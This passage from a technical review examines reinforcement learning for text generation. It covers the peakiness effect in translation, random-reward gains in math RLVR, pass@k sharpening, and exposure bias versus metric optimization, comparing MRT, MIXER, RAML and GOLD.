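GRPO spread quickly. DeepSeek used it for a large general-purpose model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), and *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, builds its account of the whole training loop around it. Yet researchers often remove or alter the parts that distinguish it from RLOO. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out the KL penalty. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* drops the division by the standard deviation, as does Dr. GRPO, another variant. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) tests a form of RLOO that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which stays stable even when the rewards within a group are nearly equal. Without the division, clipping, length averaging and KL penalty, GRPO is the leave-one-out estimator from captioning, up to a constant.

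The exact baseline may matter little in some of this work. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant of either 0, so that the model learns only from correct answers, or 1, so that it learns only from wrong ones. Both reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO, as theory predicts when batches are large enough to average out the noise. However, the paper notes that earlier work found an advantage in learning only from wrong answers.

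The greedy baseline is also still in use. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ReMax, an RLHF method, subtracts the reward of the greedy response. *CoRoVA* (2025) uses self-critical training rather than GRPO for code completion because self-critical training avoids computing gradients for several samples per input. In captioning, *VCap* (2026) trains image and video models with GRPO. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026), which describes changes between pairs of aerial or satellite images, still compares one sampled caption with one greedy caption, and combines this with a cross-entropy loss.

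## How the updates change the model's output probabilities

Most of the methods described so far learn from outputs the model samples, so a word's reward can raise its probability only if the model samples that word. Choshen and colleagues argued in 2019 that this severely limits what reinforcement learning can do for a translation model. Supervised training has already concentrated the model's probability on a few words at each step. Reinforcement learning then typically draws between one and 20 samples at a time and runs for at most about 100 epochs, so the model rarely samples more than a few different words after any given prefix, and most of these were already probable. If they earn a positive reward, training raises their probability further, even when a lower-ranked word would earn more.

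Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect. They measured peakiness by the probability of the most likely word, the total probability of the ten most likely words, and the entropy, which is lower when the probabilities are more concentrated.

### Why favored words gain first

This can happen even without noise in the gradient. Suppose the best next word is "killed", with a reward of 2 and a probability of 0.05. The model's most likely word is "shot", with a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.60. The remaining 0.35 is spread thinly over thousands of words with no reward. The expected reward is 0.60 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.70.

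On average, REINFORCE changes a word's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. For "killed" this is 0.05 × 1.30 = +0.065, and for "shot" it is 0.60 × 0.30 = +0.18. A step of size one increases the expected reward and raises the probability of "shot" from 60 to 64 percent, but it lowers the probability of "killed", the best word, from 5.0 to 4.8 percent.

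The trend eventually reverses. As the unrewarded words lose probability, the expected reward approaches 1 and the updates stop raising the probability of "shot". But the reversal can take a very long time, because the gradient for "killed" is proportional to its small probability. The same factor kept Bahdanau and colleagues' actor from recovering. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change this calculation.

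### Updates from a constant reward

If every output earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and the average gradient is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not change the gradient on average. Each individual update still raises the score of whichever word the model sampled.

If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling the likely word raises its score by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2, which widens the gap between them by 0.4. Sampling the unlikely word narrows the gap by 1.6. The average change in the gap is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, but four out of five updates make the distribution more peaked.

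Choshen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 word distributions from a trained translation model, applying one update with a constant reward to each. The updates were far more likely to raise the top word's probability than to lower it, and the average entropy fell from 2.90 to 2.85. Entropy can fall on average even though the average change in the scores is zero, because entropy is not a linear function of the scores. Whether it falls or rises depends on the starting probabilities. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that with two options and random rewards, entropy falls on average if the more likely option starts with a probability below 0.824, and rises if it starts above that.

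Updates also shrink as a word's probability approaches 1. Sampling a word with a probability of 0.99 raises its score by only 0.01. A distribution that has become peaky therefore tends to stay peaky for a long time.

### The simulations

To see how long it takes to promote a better word, Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the target word, 1 for the ten words that were initially most probable, and 0 for all others. They averaged the results over 100 starting distributions.

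The target reliably reached first place within 100,000 updates only if it started in second. Targets that started third or fourth gained some probability but did not reach first place. Those that started lower showed hardly any visible increase even after a million updates, roughly the number that Choshen and colleagues estimated for a real training run. The entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the model became almost certain of its choice, which was usually wrong.

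The simulation made learning easier than it is in real training in some ways, because the reward had no noise, every update concerned the same choice, and the learning rate was 0.1, about 1,000 times the usual value. The rate was set this high because lower rates brought no improvement. The simulation also made learning harder in one way, because it did not share parameters across prefixes. A real network does, so learning to write "killed" after one prefix can also raise its probability after similar ones.

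Simulated MRT with 20 samples and $\alpha = 0.005$ also promoted targets from second place but did poorly with those that started third or lower. It increased peakiness only slightly, probably because it weights each sample relative to the others, so words outside the sample don't lose probability.

### The same BLEU gain from a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues then trained a full German-English system with REINFORCE. The reward for each word was the average BLEU of 20 sampled completions. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning used WMT15, a standard translation dataset.

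| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 30.31 |
| REINFORCE with a BLEU reward | 30.73 |
| REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 | 30.72 |

The constant reward contains no information about which translations are good, yet it produced almost the same gain. With the BLEU reward, average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, so the model's output distribution had become more peaked. The changes in how the model ranked words also matched the simulations. The reference word ranked first more often and second less often, with little consistent change in the rest of the top ten. In about half of the cases where the supervised model had not ranked the reference word first, it had ranked it fourth or lower, so reinforcement learning probably had little chance of moving it to first place.

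Choshen and colleagues concluded that the gain might come partly from peakiness and not from the reward. They also pointed to earlier language-modeling work in which just sharpening the output probabilities gave gains similar to those from adversarial training. But peakiness alone can't fully explain the gain, because sharpening every distribution without changing how words rank by probability leaves the greedy output the same. Such sharpening can change which sentence beam search selects, but greedy decoding can improve only if the ranking of some words changes.

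### A test on a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in 2021 that the model in the original experiment had little left to learn, since reinforcement learning reused the data from supervised training. They trained a German-English model on the TED talks from IWSLT 2014, then continued with reinforcement learning on the same talks. For comparison, they used reinforcement learning to adapt a model trained on WMT15 to those talks. The reward was sentence-level BLEU, and they ran each experiment three times.

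The table gives BLEU scores with a beam size of five. The last column shows how much the average probability of the most likely word rose during adaptation, relative to its starting value.

| Training | Same domain | New domain | Rise in top word's probability (new domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 | |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| REINFORCE | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
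| REINFORCE, rescaled rewards | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
| REINFORCE, average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| MRT | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
| Supervised training on the talks | | 29.38 | 25% |

On familiar data, no method gained much more than half a point. On the new domain, plain REINFORCE gained 2.3 points and MRT gained 6.7, about three quarters of the gain from supervised training on the reference translations. The constant reward made translations worse at the original learning rate and produced an average gain of only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate.

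These results are strong evidence against peakiness as the main cause of the adaptation gains. The constant reward increased peakiness the most but did not improve BLEU, whereas supervised training increased it the least and improved BLEU the most. The constant reward also lowered the average probability of the reference words by 0.12, while REINFORCE raised it by 0.10 and MRT by 0.13.

MRT concentrated the model's output probabilities much more here than the simulations would suggest. It also raised the probability of the reference words more than any other reward-based method did, so some of that concentration was on those words.

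### Negative rewards and temperature

BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline even a bad sample becomes more probable. Subtracting a running average of past rewards as the baseline improved on plain REINFORCE by 1.9 points on the new domain.

Rescaling the rewards in each batch to run from −0.5 to 0.5 added 0.9 points. Some of this gain may come from larger updates, since rescaling also increases the differences between rewards.

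Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied the temperature $\tau$, which divides the scores before the softmax. If two words have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 at $\tau = 1$, the less likely word has a probability of about 0.14 at $\tau = 1.2$ and about 0.06 at $\tau = 0.8$. A higher temperature therefore makes the model sample unlikely words more often.

On familiar data, a temperature of 1.2 moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks and cut the rise in the top word's probability from 25 to 17 percent. Subtracting a baseline also helped low-ranked words move up, so a low rank is not permanent, although BLEU hardly changed. On the new domain, more exploration lowered BLEU, from 23.82 at a temperature of 0.8 to 21.58 at 1.2, probably because the model had learned little about the talks and its less likely words were mostly bad ones. Among the temperature runs, peakier models did score higher,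 so the evidence against peakiness as the explanation for the gains comes mainly from the constant reward.

### Where the two experiments still disagree

Both papers found small gains when reinforcement learning reused the supervised data, but only Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested rewards that provided new information. This explains why they found REINFORCE useful while the other paper's conclusions were pessimistic. Even if REINFORCE is slow to find low-ranked words, as in the simulations, it could still produce large gains on a domain where many good words are already near the top.

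The two papers' results still conflict on the constant reward and on baselines. Training with a constant reward gained 0.41 points in one paper and 0.01 in the other on familiar data. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline from the reward stopped their translation model from learning, and took this as a sign that the gains came from something other than the reward. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer got better results with a baseline than with any other method that used one sample.

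The experiments differed in data, network size and the way they assigned rewards to words, and neither paper varied these one at a time. Choshen and colleagues also used a much higher learning rate, 0.005 with a decay schedule, than Kiegeland and Kreutzer, who used 0.00001 on familiar data. A higher rate lets random updates change the model more. Choshen and colleagues decided when to stop training based on validation scores, so they could have stopped when a randomly drifting model happened to score well. That might explain some of the constant-reward gain, but nobody has tested it on their system.

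### Random rewards in mathematical reasoning

The same dispute returned over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which large language models learn to solve problems whose answers a program can check. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, with correct rewards and several faulty ones. The starting model solved 49.4 percent of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 points when only wrong answers were rewarded, and 21.4 points when a coin toss decided each reward.

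In theory, a random reward without clipping produces an average gradient of zero, as a constant reward does. The gain had to come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues found one source, the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions even though it could not run the code. It did this in 65 percent of solutions, and it was right 61 percent of the time with code but only 35 percent without. Random rewards increased the use of code to more than 90 percent. Forcing each solution to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

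Llama and OLMo models lacked a useful habit of this kind, and mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, faulty rewards changed the Qwen model's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using faulty rewards as a control in future experiments, much as Choshen and colleagues had used a constant reward.

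### Competing explanations for the random-reward gains

Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gains to clipping. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by more than a set proportion, here 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more often than for common ones, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. With clipping turned off, random rewards produced no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance.

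Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than that of the rest of the update. That calculation is not decisive, because with random rewards the rest of the update averages out over many steps and the effect of clipping does not. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because runs without clipping often improved while their entropy rose, which shows that the model's output distribution did not need to become more peaked for the gain to occur. One Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable.

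The paper's explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models because most of the answers rewarded by chance are correct. This may explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but it can't explain an improvement on average. By the paper's formula, the expected damage equals the entire advantage that accurate rewards would have given to correct answers, so random rewards don't favor correct answers on average.

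Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to such contamination. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from their first 60 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama. The review also reports that only correct rewards brought stable gains on uncontaminated problems. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that as training with wrong rewards progressed, the model became more certain of the MATH-500 answers but less able to predict the text as a whole. They traced the retrieval of memorized answers to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or suppress it by adjusting particular neurons there.

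Memorization can't fully explain the gains from random rewards either, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterward, when training had moved on to more selected and task-focused data. Both versions learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later version had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. The difference must come from the models, since everything else was identical.

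Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. A model that began at 20.5 percent rose to as high as 68.5 percent when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, but never exceeded 23 percent without it. They conclude that random updates can strengthen useful behavior that the prompt brings out.

The 68.5 percent score is the best of 32 runs, and choosing the best run by its test accuracy reintroduces information about correct answers that the reward had left out. The averages, which are much lower, are a better guide to what random rewards do. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later one reached 80 percent in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average.

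### Sharpening and new abilities

Experiments with random rewards show that training can draw out existing behavior. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether correct rewards do more than this. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse when $k$ was large. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

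Training can sharpen a model, making its usual successes more frequent and its rare ones rarer. This can raise average accuracy while lowering the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and training raises the first rate to 95 percent and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 26 to 47.5 percent, but the expected share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts falls from about 96 to 50 percent.

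In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba found that reinforcement learning left token probabilities nearly unchanged at more than 83 percent of positions with one method and more than 98 percent with another. Where they did change, training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible, as Choshen and colleagues had found for translation. Replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered the gain in accuracy. A few changed tokens can therefore affect a long solution far more than the 0.4 BLEU points in the translation experiment might suggest.

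*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the gradients concentrate on rare tokens. This is compatible with the idea that favored words gain most. Both are true in the two-word example, where the model seldom samples the unlikely word but the update is four times as large when it does.

The limit on exploration is most severe for problems that the model never solves, because there are no correct answers to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems need some additional structure before rewards can help. However, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed on every attempt. Restricting updates to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level,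 while training on easier ones lowered it. Overall pass@k can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new problems, because continued training on problems it already solves narrows its answers.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's starting point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning that began directly from a pretraining checkpoint improved results with both one attempt and 32. The proposed explanation is that sharpening occurs when supervised training has already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving little to discover. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had seen a similar contrast between familiar and new data in translation.

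## Train-test mismatch or metric optimization: which produced the gains

MIXER and minimum risk training (MRT) both train on the model's own prefixes and use the metric in the loss, so their gains over cross-entropy can't show which change produced them. Some other methods make only one of these changes, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

| | Loss ignores the metric | Loss uses a metric |
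|---|---|---|
| **Reference prefixes** | Teacher forcing | Reward-augmented maximum likelihood |
| **The model's own prefixes** | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER, MRT |

If exposure bias did most of the damage, Data as Demonstrator should come close to MIXER. If metric mismatch did, reward-augmented maximum likelihood should.

### Data as Demonstrator against MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues tested Data as Demonstrator, the form of scheduled sampling described earlier, on all three of their tasks. They also tried their own method, End-to-End BackProp, which feeds the model a weighted blend of its most probable words from the previous step. Like Data as Demonstrator, it exposes the model to its own predictions while keeping the word-level loss. All scores come from greedy decoding.

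| Training | Headlines (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.8 |
| Data as Demonstrator | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| End-to-End BackProp | 12.78 | 17.77 | 26.42 |
| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

In translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved about 80 percent of MIXER's gain without using BLEU in training. With a beam of ten, it scored higher than MIXER, 22.40 to 21.83, according to the figures that Wiseman and Rush collected. Optimizing BLEU therefore seems to have added little on this task.

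On the other two tasks, Data as Demonstrator achieved only about a quarter of MIXER's gain for captions and did worse than cross-entropy for headlines. This may be because its target is always the reference word at the current position, even when that word doesn't fit what the model has written. Headlines can be worded more freely than translations, so the model's headlines probably diverge from the reference sooner, and more of the targets no longer fit.

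End-to-End BackProp gained almost nothing in translation, although it also trains on the model's predictions. So how a method feeds those predictions to the model can matter as much as whether it does.

### Changing the metric while keeping the model's own prefixes

Ranzato and colleagues also trained two versions of MIXER on headlines, one to maximize ROUGE-2 and one to maximize BLEU, and scored each on both metrics.

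| Training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER with ROUGE-2 reward | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER with BLEU reward | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Both versions continued their own prefixes, so exposure bias can't explain the difference between them. Training on ROUGE-2 pushed BLEU well below the cross-entropy model's score. If less exposure bias had simply made the headlines better, both metrics should have risen with either reward. Longer headlines might explain the drop in BLEU, since extra words lower its precision but don't reduce ROUGE-2.

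The version trained on BLEU improved on both BLEU and ROUGE-2, achieving about 65 percent of the possible ROUGE-2 gain. Training on the model's own prefixes could explain the improvement on both metrics, but the overlap between the metrics could explain it equally well, since both count matching word pairs.

Wiseman and Rush ran a more controlled test on the same German-English translation data. They compared two versions of their beam-search training that differed only in the penalty the model received when a wrong partial translation scored above the reference or too close to it. The first version kept the penalty constant, while the second reduced it when the wrong translation had a high sentence-level BLEU.

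| Penalty | Greedy | Beam of 5 | Beam of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all errors | 25.73 | 28.21 | 27.43 |
| Scaled by BLEU | 25.99 | 28.45 | 27.58 |

In these validation scores, the metric added 0.15 to 0.26 points. On the test set, the complete method beat cross-entropy by 2.33 points with a beam of five. The method also worked without a metric on another task, putting shuffled words back in order, where it raised BLEU from 29.8 to 33.2 with the same beam.

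This test understates what a metric can do, because the reference remained the only target and BLEU only adjusted the size of the penalties. Exposure bias doesn't explain all of the remaining gains either. When Wiseman and Rush trained a model to parse sentences (to mark which word depends on which), the share of words attached correctly rose from 88.5 to 91.0 percent with a beam of five but fell from 87.3 to 86.9 percent with greedy decoding. Part of the gain therefore came from fitting the model to beam search, which corrected a mismatch between training and use that the two original complaints do not cover.

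### Reward-augmented maximum likelihood

Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, found a way to bring a reward into training without sampling from the model. They make altered copies of each reference $y^*$ and choose among them with probability

$$q(y \mid y^*; \tau) = \frac{e^{\,r(y,\, y^*)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(y',\, y^*)/\tau}}$$

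where $r$ is the reward and the temperature $\tau$ controls how far the copies stray from the reference. The model then trains on these copies with ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{y} q(y \mid y^*; \tau)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

At $\tau = 0$ the method trains only on the reference, so it reduces to teacher forcing. Suppose the reward is minus the number of wrong words and $\tau = 0.85$. A given sentence with one wrong word is then $e^{-1/0.85}$, or about 31 percent, as probable as the reference, and a given sentence with two is about 10 percent as probable. Far more sentences have errors than don't, so the model rarely trains on an unaltered reference.

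Reward-augmented training has the same target, $q$, as reinforcement learning with a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy added to the expected reward, because $q$ is the optimal policy for that objective. Reinforcement learning with this bonus minimizes $\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, which requires samples from the model as it changes. Reward-augmented training minimizes $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$ using samples from a fixed distribution, which can be prepared in advance. It also doesn't need to start from a supervised model, because every sample already resembles the reference.

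On TIMIT, a small speech recognition benchmark, the share of misrecognized speech sounds fell from 22.18 to 19.89 percent, averaged over four runs. On English-French translation with 36 million sentence pairs, average BLEU rose from 36.50 to 36.91 at the best of five temperatures. All five beat the cross-entropy model, the worst by only 0.07 points.

In translation, these results are not good evidence that optimizing the metric produced the gains, because the reward was not the test metric and the prefixes contained errors. Norouzi and colleagues used a reward that counted only substituted words and left rewards based on BLEU to future work. With the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police shot the gunman" and "police killed the banana" get the same reward. In speech recognition, the reward matched the test metric, since both count edits, and the gain was larger. But random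 changes to the targets can also produce gains by keeping a model from memorizing a small data set.

The altered copies also serve as prefixes. If the copy is "police shot the gunman", the model learns to write "the" after "police shot", a prefix that never occurs in the reference. The errors are random and may not resemble the model's own, but the model still learns to continue a text that contains a mistake. Reward-augmented training therefore belongs only partly in the cell for metric optimization with reference prefixes, and its 0.4-point gain in translation is weak evidence about BLEU as an objective.

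### Translation outside the training domain

Exposure bias should do the most harm when the model makes many mistakes, such as on unfamiliar text. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with MRT. They trained German-English models on medical texts and tested them on medical texts and four other domains: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They also trained German-Romansh models on legal texts and tested them on blogs. For MRT, they sampled four translations per sentence and scored them with smoothed sentence-level BLEU. The table gives average BLEU over three training runs, starting from models with label smoothing.

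| Test data | Cross-entropy | MRT |
|---|---|---|
| German-English, same domain | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| German-English, other domains | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| German-Romansh, same domain | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| German-Romansh, other domain | 18.0 | 18.7 |

MRT helped only on unfamiliar text. On a third data set, the TED talks, it did gain 0.5 points within the domain.

Two native German speakers then looked for hallucinations, which Wang and Sennrich define as translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Outside the training domain, MRT reduced the share of hallucinated translations from 33 to 26 percent. Within the training domain, the cross-entropy model hallucinated in only about 1 percent of cases. The cross-entropy model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", which sounds like a medical leaflet. The MRT model wrote "We have found it".

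Higher BLEU does not fully explain the drop in hallucinations. Label smoothing alone raised BLEU on unfamiliar domains by 1.5 points, almost twice as much as MRT did afterward, but reduced hallucinations only from 35 to 33 percent.

To look for the mechanism, Wang and Sennrich gave each model an unfamiliar source sentence with two candidate translations: the reference and a distractor, a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They recorded the probability each model assigned to every word. The cross-entropy model gave the reference a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, it gave the distractor's continuation about the same probability as the reference's. Once such a model has begun a hallucination, the later probabilities therefore do little to penalize it. MRT widened the gap between the reference and the distractor at later positions.

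The same pattern explains why a wider beam can make translations worse. A wider beam is more likely to retain a hallucination despite its improbable first words, and the hallucination can then score higher than a good translation. When the beam grew from 4 to 50, the cross-entropy model's BLEU on unfamiliar domains fell by 1.8 points and the MRT model's by 1.1.

Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias partly causes hallucinations. The distractor test supports them, because it shows directly that the cross-entropy model relies too much on its prefix. But comparing MRT with cross-entropy does not show whether MRT reduced hallucinations by reducing exposure bias or by optimizing the metric. MRT penalizes hallucinations through BLEU, because a hallucinated sample shares few words with the reference, scores near zero and becomes less probable. A method that used BLEU with reference prefixes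 might have reduced them too.

### Does the model listen to the source or to its own prefix?

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this reliance inside the network. Their technique, layerwise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the model's highest-scoring word and divides it among the neurons that produced it, layer by layer, down to the input words. The total stays the same at every layer, so the shares of the source sentence and the prefix add up to one.

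When Voita and her colleagues gave a cross-entropy model a random but fluent prefix, the source's share of influence on the model's predictions dropped sharply, even when the prefix was a single word. With longer random prefixes, the MRT model relied on the source more than any other model they tested.

The study also included a control that used no metric. Target-side word dropout replaces 10 percent of the words in the prefix with random words during otherwise ordinary training. This also increased the source's share, though less than MRT did with random prefixes, while applying the same dropout to the source sentence reduced it. These results are the best evidence that imperfect prefixes alone can make a model rely more on the source. However, MRT concentrated that reliance on fewer source words, while both kinds of dropout spread it more widely. This difference could come from the metric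 or from training on real mistakes instead of random ones.

A model that relies more on the source does not necessarily translate better, and training on more data can also increase this reliance, as Voita and colleagues found in ordinary models.

Training a model on its own outputs does not help without a signal for how to improve them. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted a translation model to a new domain, they also tried self-training, using the model's own translations of the new texts as references. It gained at most 0.1 BLEU, as little as training with a constant reward. This does not show that exposure bias is harmless, because self-training only reinforces what the model already writes, while correcting exposure bias requires a good continuation for each flawed prefix.

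Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, used "exposure bias" more broadly, for harm from faulty training pairs. They adapted models to summaries of medical articles, where the English text often included a title in square brackets that was missing from the German or Spanish version. When given one such title, the cross-entropy model wrote only "Zusammenfassung" ("Summary"), while the minimum risk training (MRT) model translated the title into German. Across four translation directions, MRT gained 0.2 to 0.8 BLEU on validation data.

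The objective could explain this even if the prefixes had no effect. Teacher forcing trains the model to reproduce a faulty reference word for word. In MRT, a reference that matches none of the samples gives them all similarly low scores, so the update is small. Removing the pairs with titles and training with cross-entropy alone raised German-English BLEU from 41.1 to 41.4, slightly more than MRT achieved on the full data, but it hurt English-German translation.

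Researchers had also cited a simpler sign of accumulating errors, that the ends of translations tend to be worse than the beginnings. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) concluded that error propagation contributes to this, but that earlier work had overstated its role and the structure of the language matters more. The left part of a translation tended to be more accurate in English, but the right part tended to be more accurate in Japanese. If accumulating errors were the main cause, a model that writes from left to right should be more accurate on the left in both languages.

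### How much there is to explain in strong models

The large gains of 2015 came from weak models. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) applied REINFORCE with a BLEU reward to Transformers, which had replaced recurrent networks in the best translation systems. They trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs for English-German and 24 million for English and Chinese, decoded with a beam of six, and averaged results over at least five runs.

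| Training | English-German | English-Chinese | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE on beam-search outputs | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| REINFORCE on sampled outputs | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| Sampled outputs, per-word rewards, cross-entropy term | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

The best version gained only 0.46 to 0.75 points. This gain combines the effects of training on the model's own prefixes, optimizing BLEU and everything else the updates changed, so each separate effect was probably small.

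In use, these models continue prefixes produced by beam search. If the gains came mainly from training on the same kind of prefix, training on beam-search outputs should have worked at least as well as training on samples, but it gained almost nothing. Wu and his colleagues suggest that samples give the model more to learn from because they are more varied. Edunov and colleagues had found that beam-search outputs worked better than samples, but their method compares several candidates for the same sentence, so even similar candidates provide a contrast.

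Another experiment in the study shows that the reward need not contain information from a human translator. For Chinese sentences without a reference, Wu and colleagues used the model's own beam-search translation as the reference and rewarded samples for resembling it. Chinese-English BLEU rose from 24.29 to 25.22, slightly more than with real references. Ordinary cross-entropy training on the original data plus the same machine-made pairs reached 25.31, so the additional text probably accounts for much of that gain.

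Additional text also helped more than reinforcement learning did. Adding Chinese and English texts without human translations brought the supervised model to 26.13, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 26.73. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), however, described gains over strong baselines of this kind as difficult to obtain.

Comparing greedy decoding with beam search gives further evidence about the source of the gains. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments on familiar data, MRT's gain fell from 1.03 points with greedy decoding to 0.56 with a beam of five. MIXER and actor-critic training also lost part of their lead under beam search. Beam search doesn't use BLEU, so the part of the gain that disappears with it seems to come from making good outputs easier to find. Optimizing the metric probably contributed more in captioning, where self-critical training kept most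 of its lead under beam search.

### GOLD: a gain without either change

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, improved on cross-entropy without sampling from the model and without using the test metric. Their method, GOLD, trains on reference prefixes and reference words. It differs from teacher forcing in the weight it gives each word:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{t} p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)\; \hat{Q}_t\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

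The first factor is the model's current probability for the reference word. The second, $\hat{Q}_t$, estimates how good the word and the next few words are. In the most successful version, $\hat{Q}_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that the original cross-entropy model gave to those words.

With $\hat{Q}_t$ fixed at 1, GOLD raises the score of a reference word with probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$, while cross-entropy training raises it by $1-p$. The increase is 0.24 instead of 0.40 for a word with probability 0.6, and about 0.02 instead of 0.98 for a word with probability 0.02. GOLD therefore learns mainly from words that are already plausible under the model and learns little from the rest, although Pang and He reduced this effect by setting a minimum weight.

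"Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations" compared GOLD with policy-gradient training on two tasks, writing a question about a passage and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The policy-gradient updates used the model's own samples, with BLEU as the reward for questions and ROUGE-2 for summaries, and alternated with cross-entropy updates.

| Training | Questions (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-2) |
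|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 14.23 | 17.10 |
| Cross-entropy, then policy gradient | 14.55 | 17.35 |
| GOLD, all references equally good | 14.96 | 17.16 |
| GOLD, estimated quality | 16.10 | 17.81 |
| GOLD, then policy gradient | 16.38 | 18.14 |

GOLD gained several times as much as the policy gradient, although it made neither of the changes in the two-by-two table. On the TED talks, it raised a Transformer from 34.64 to 35.45 BLEU, while Wang and Sennrich's MRT raised BLEU from 34.7 to 35.2. Human raters also preferred GOLD's outputs more often than those of cross-entropy models.

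GOLD and REINFORCE share the factor $p$, which makes both slow to promote unlikely words. Some of the gains credited to better prefixes or to the metric may have come from this shift toward words the model can predict reliably. The shift also reduces coverage. On question generation, the model's perplexity on the references rose from 29 to 158, so many human-written questions became much less probable even as BLEU improved.

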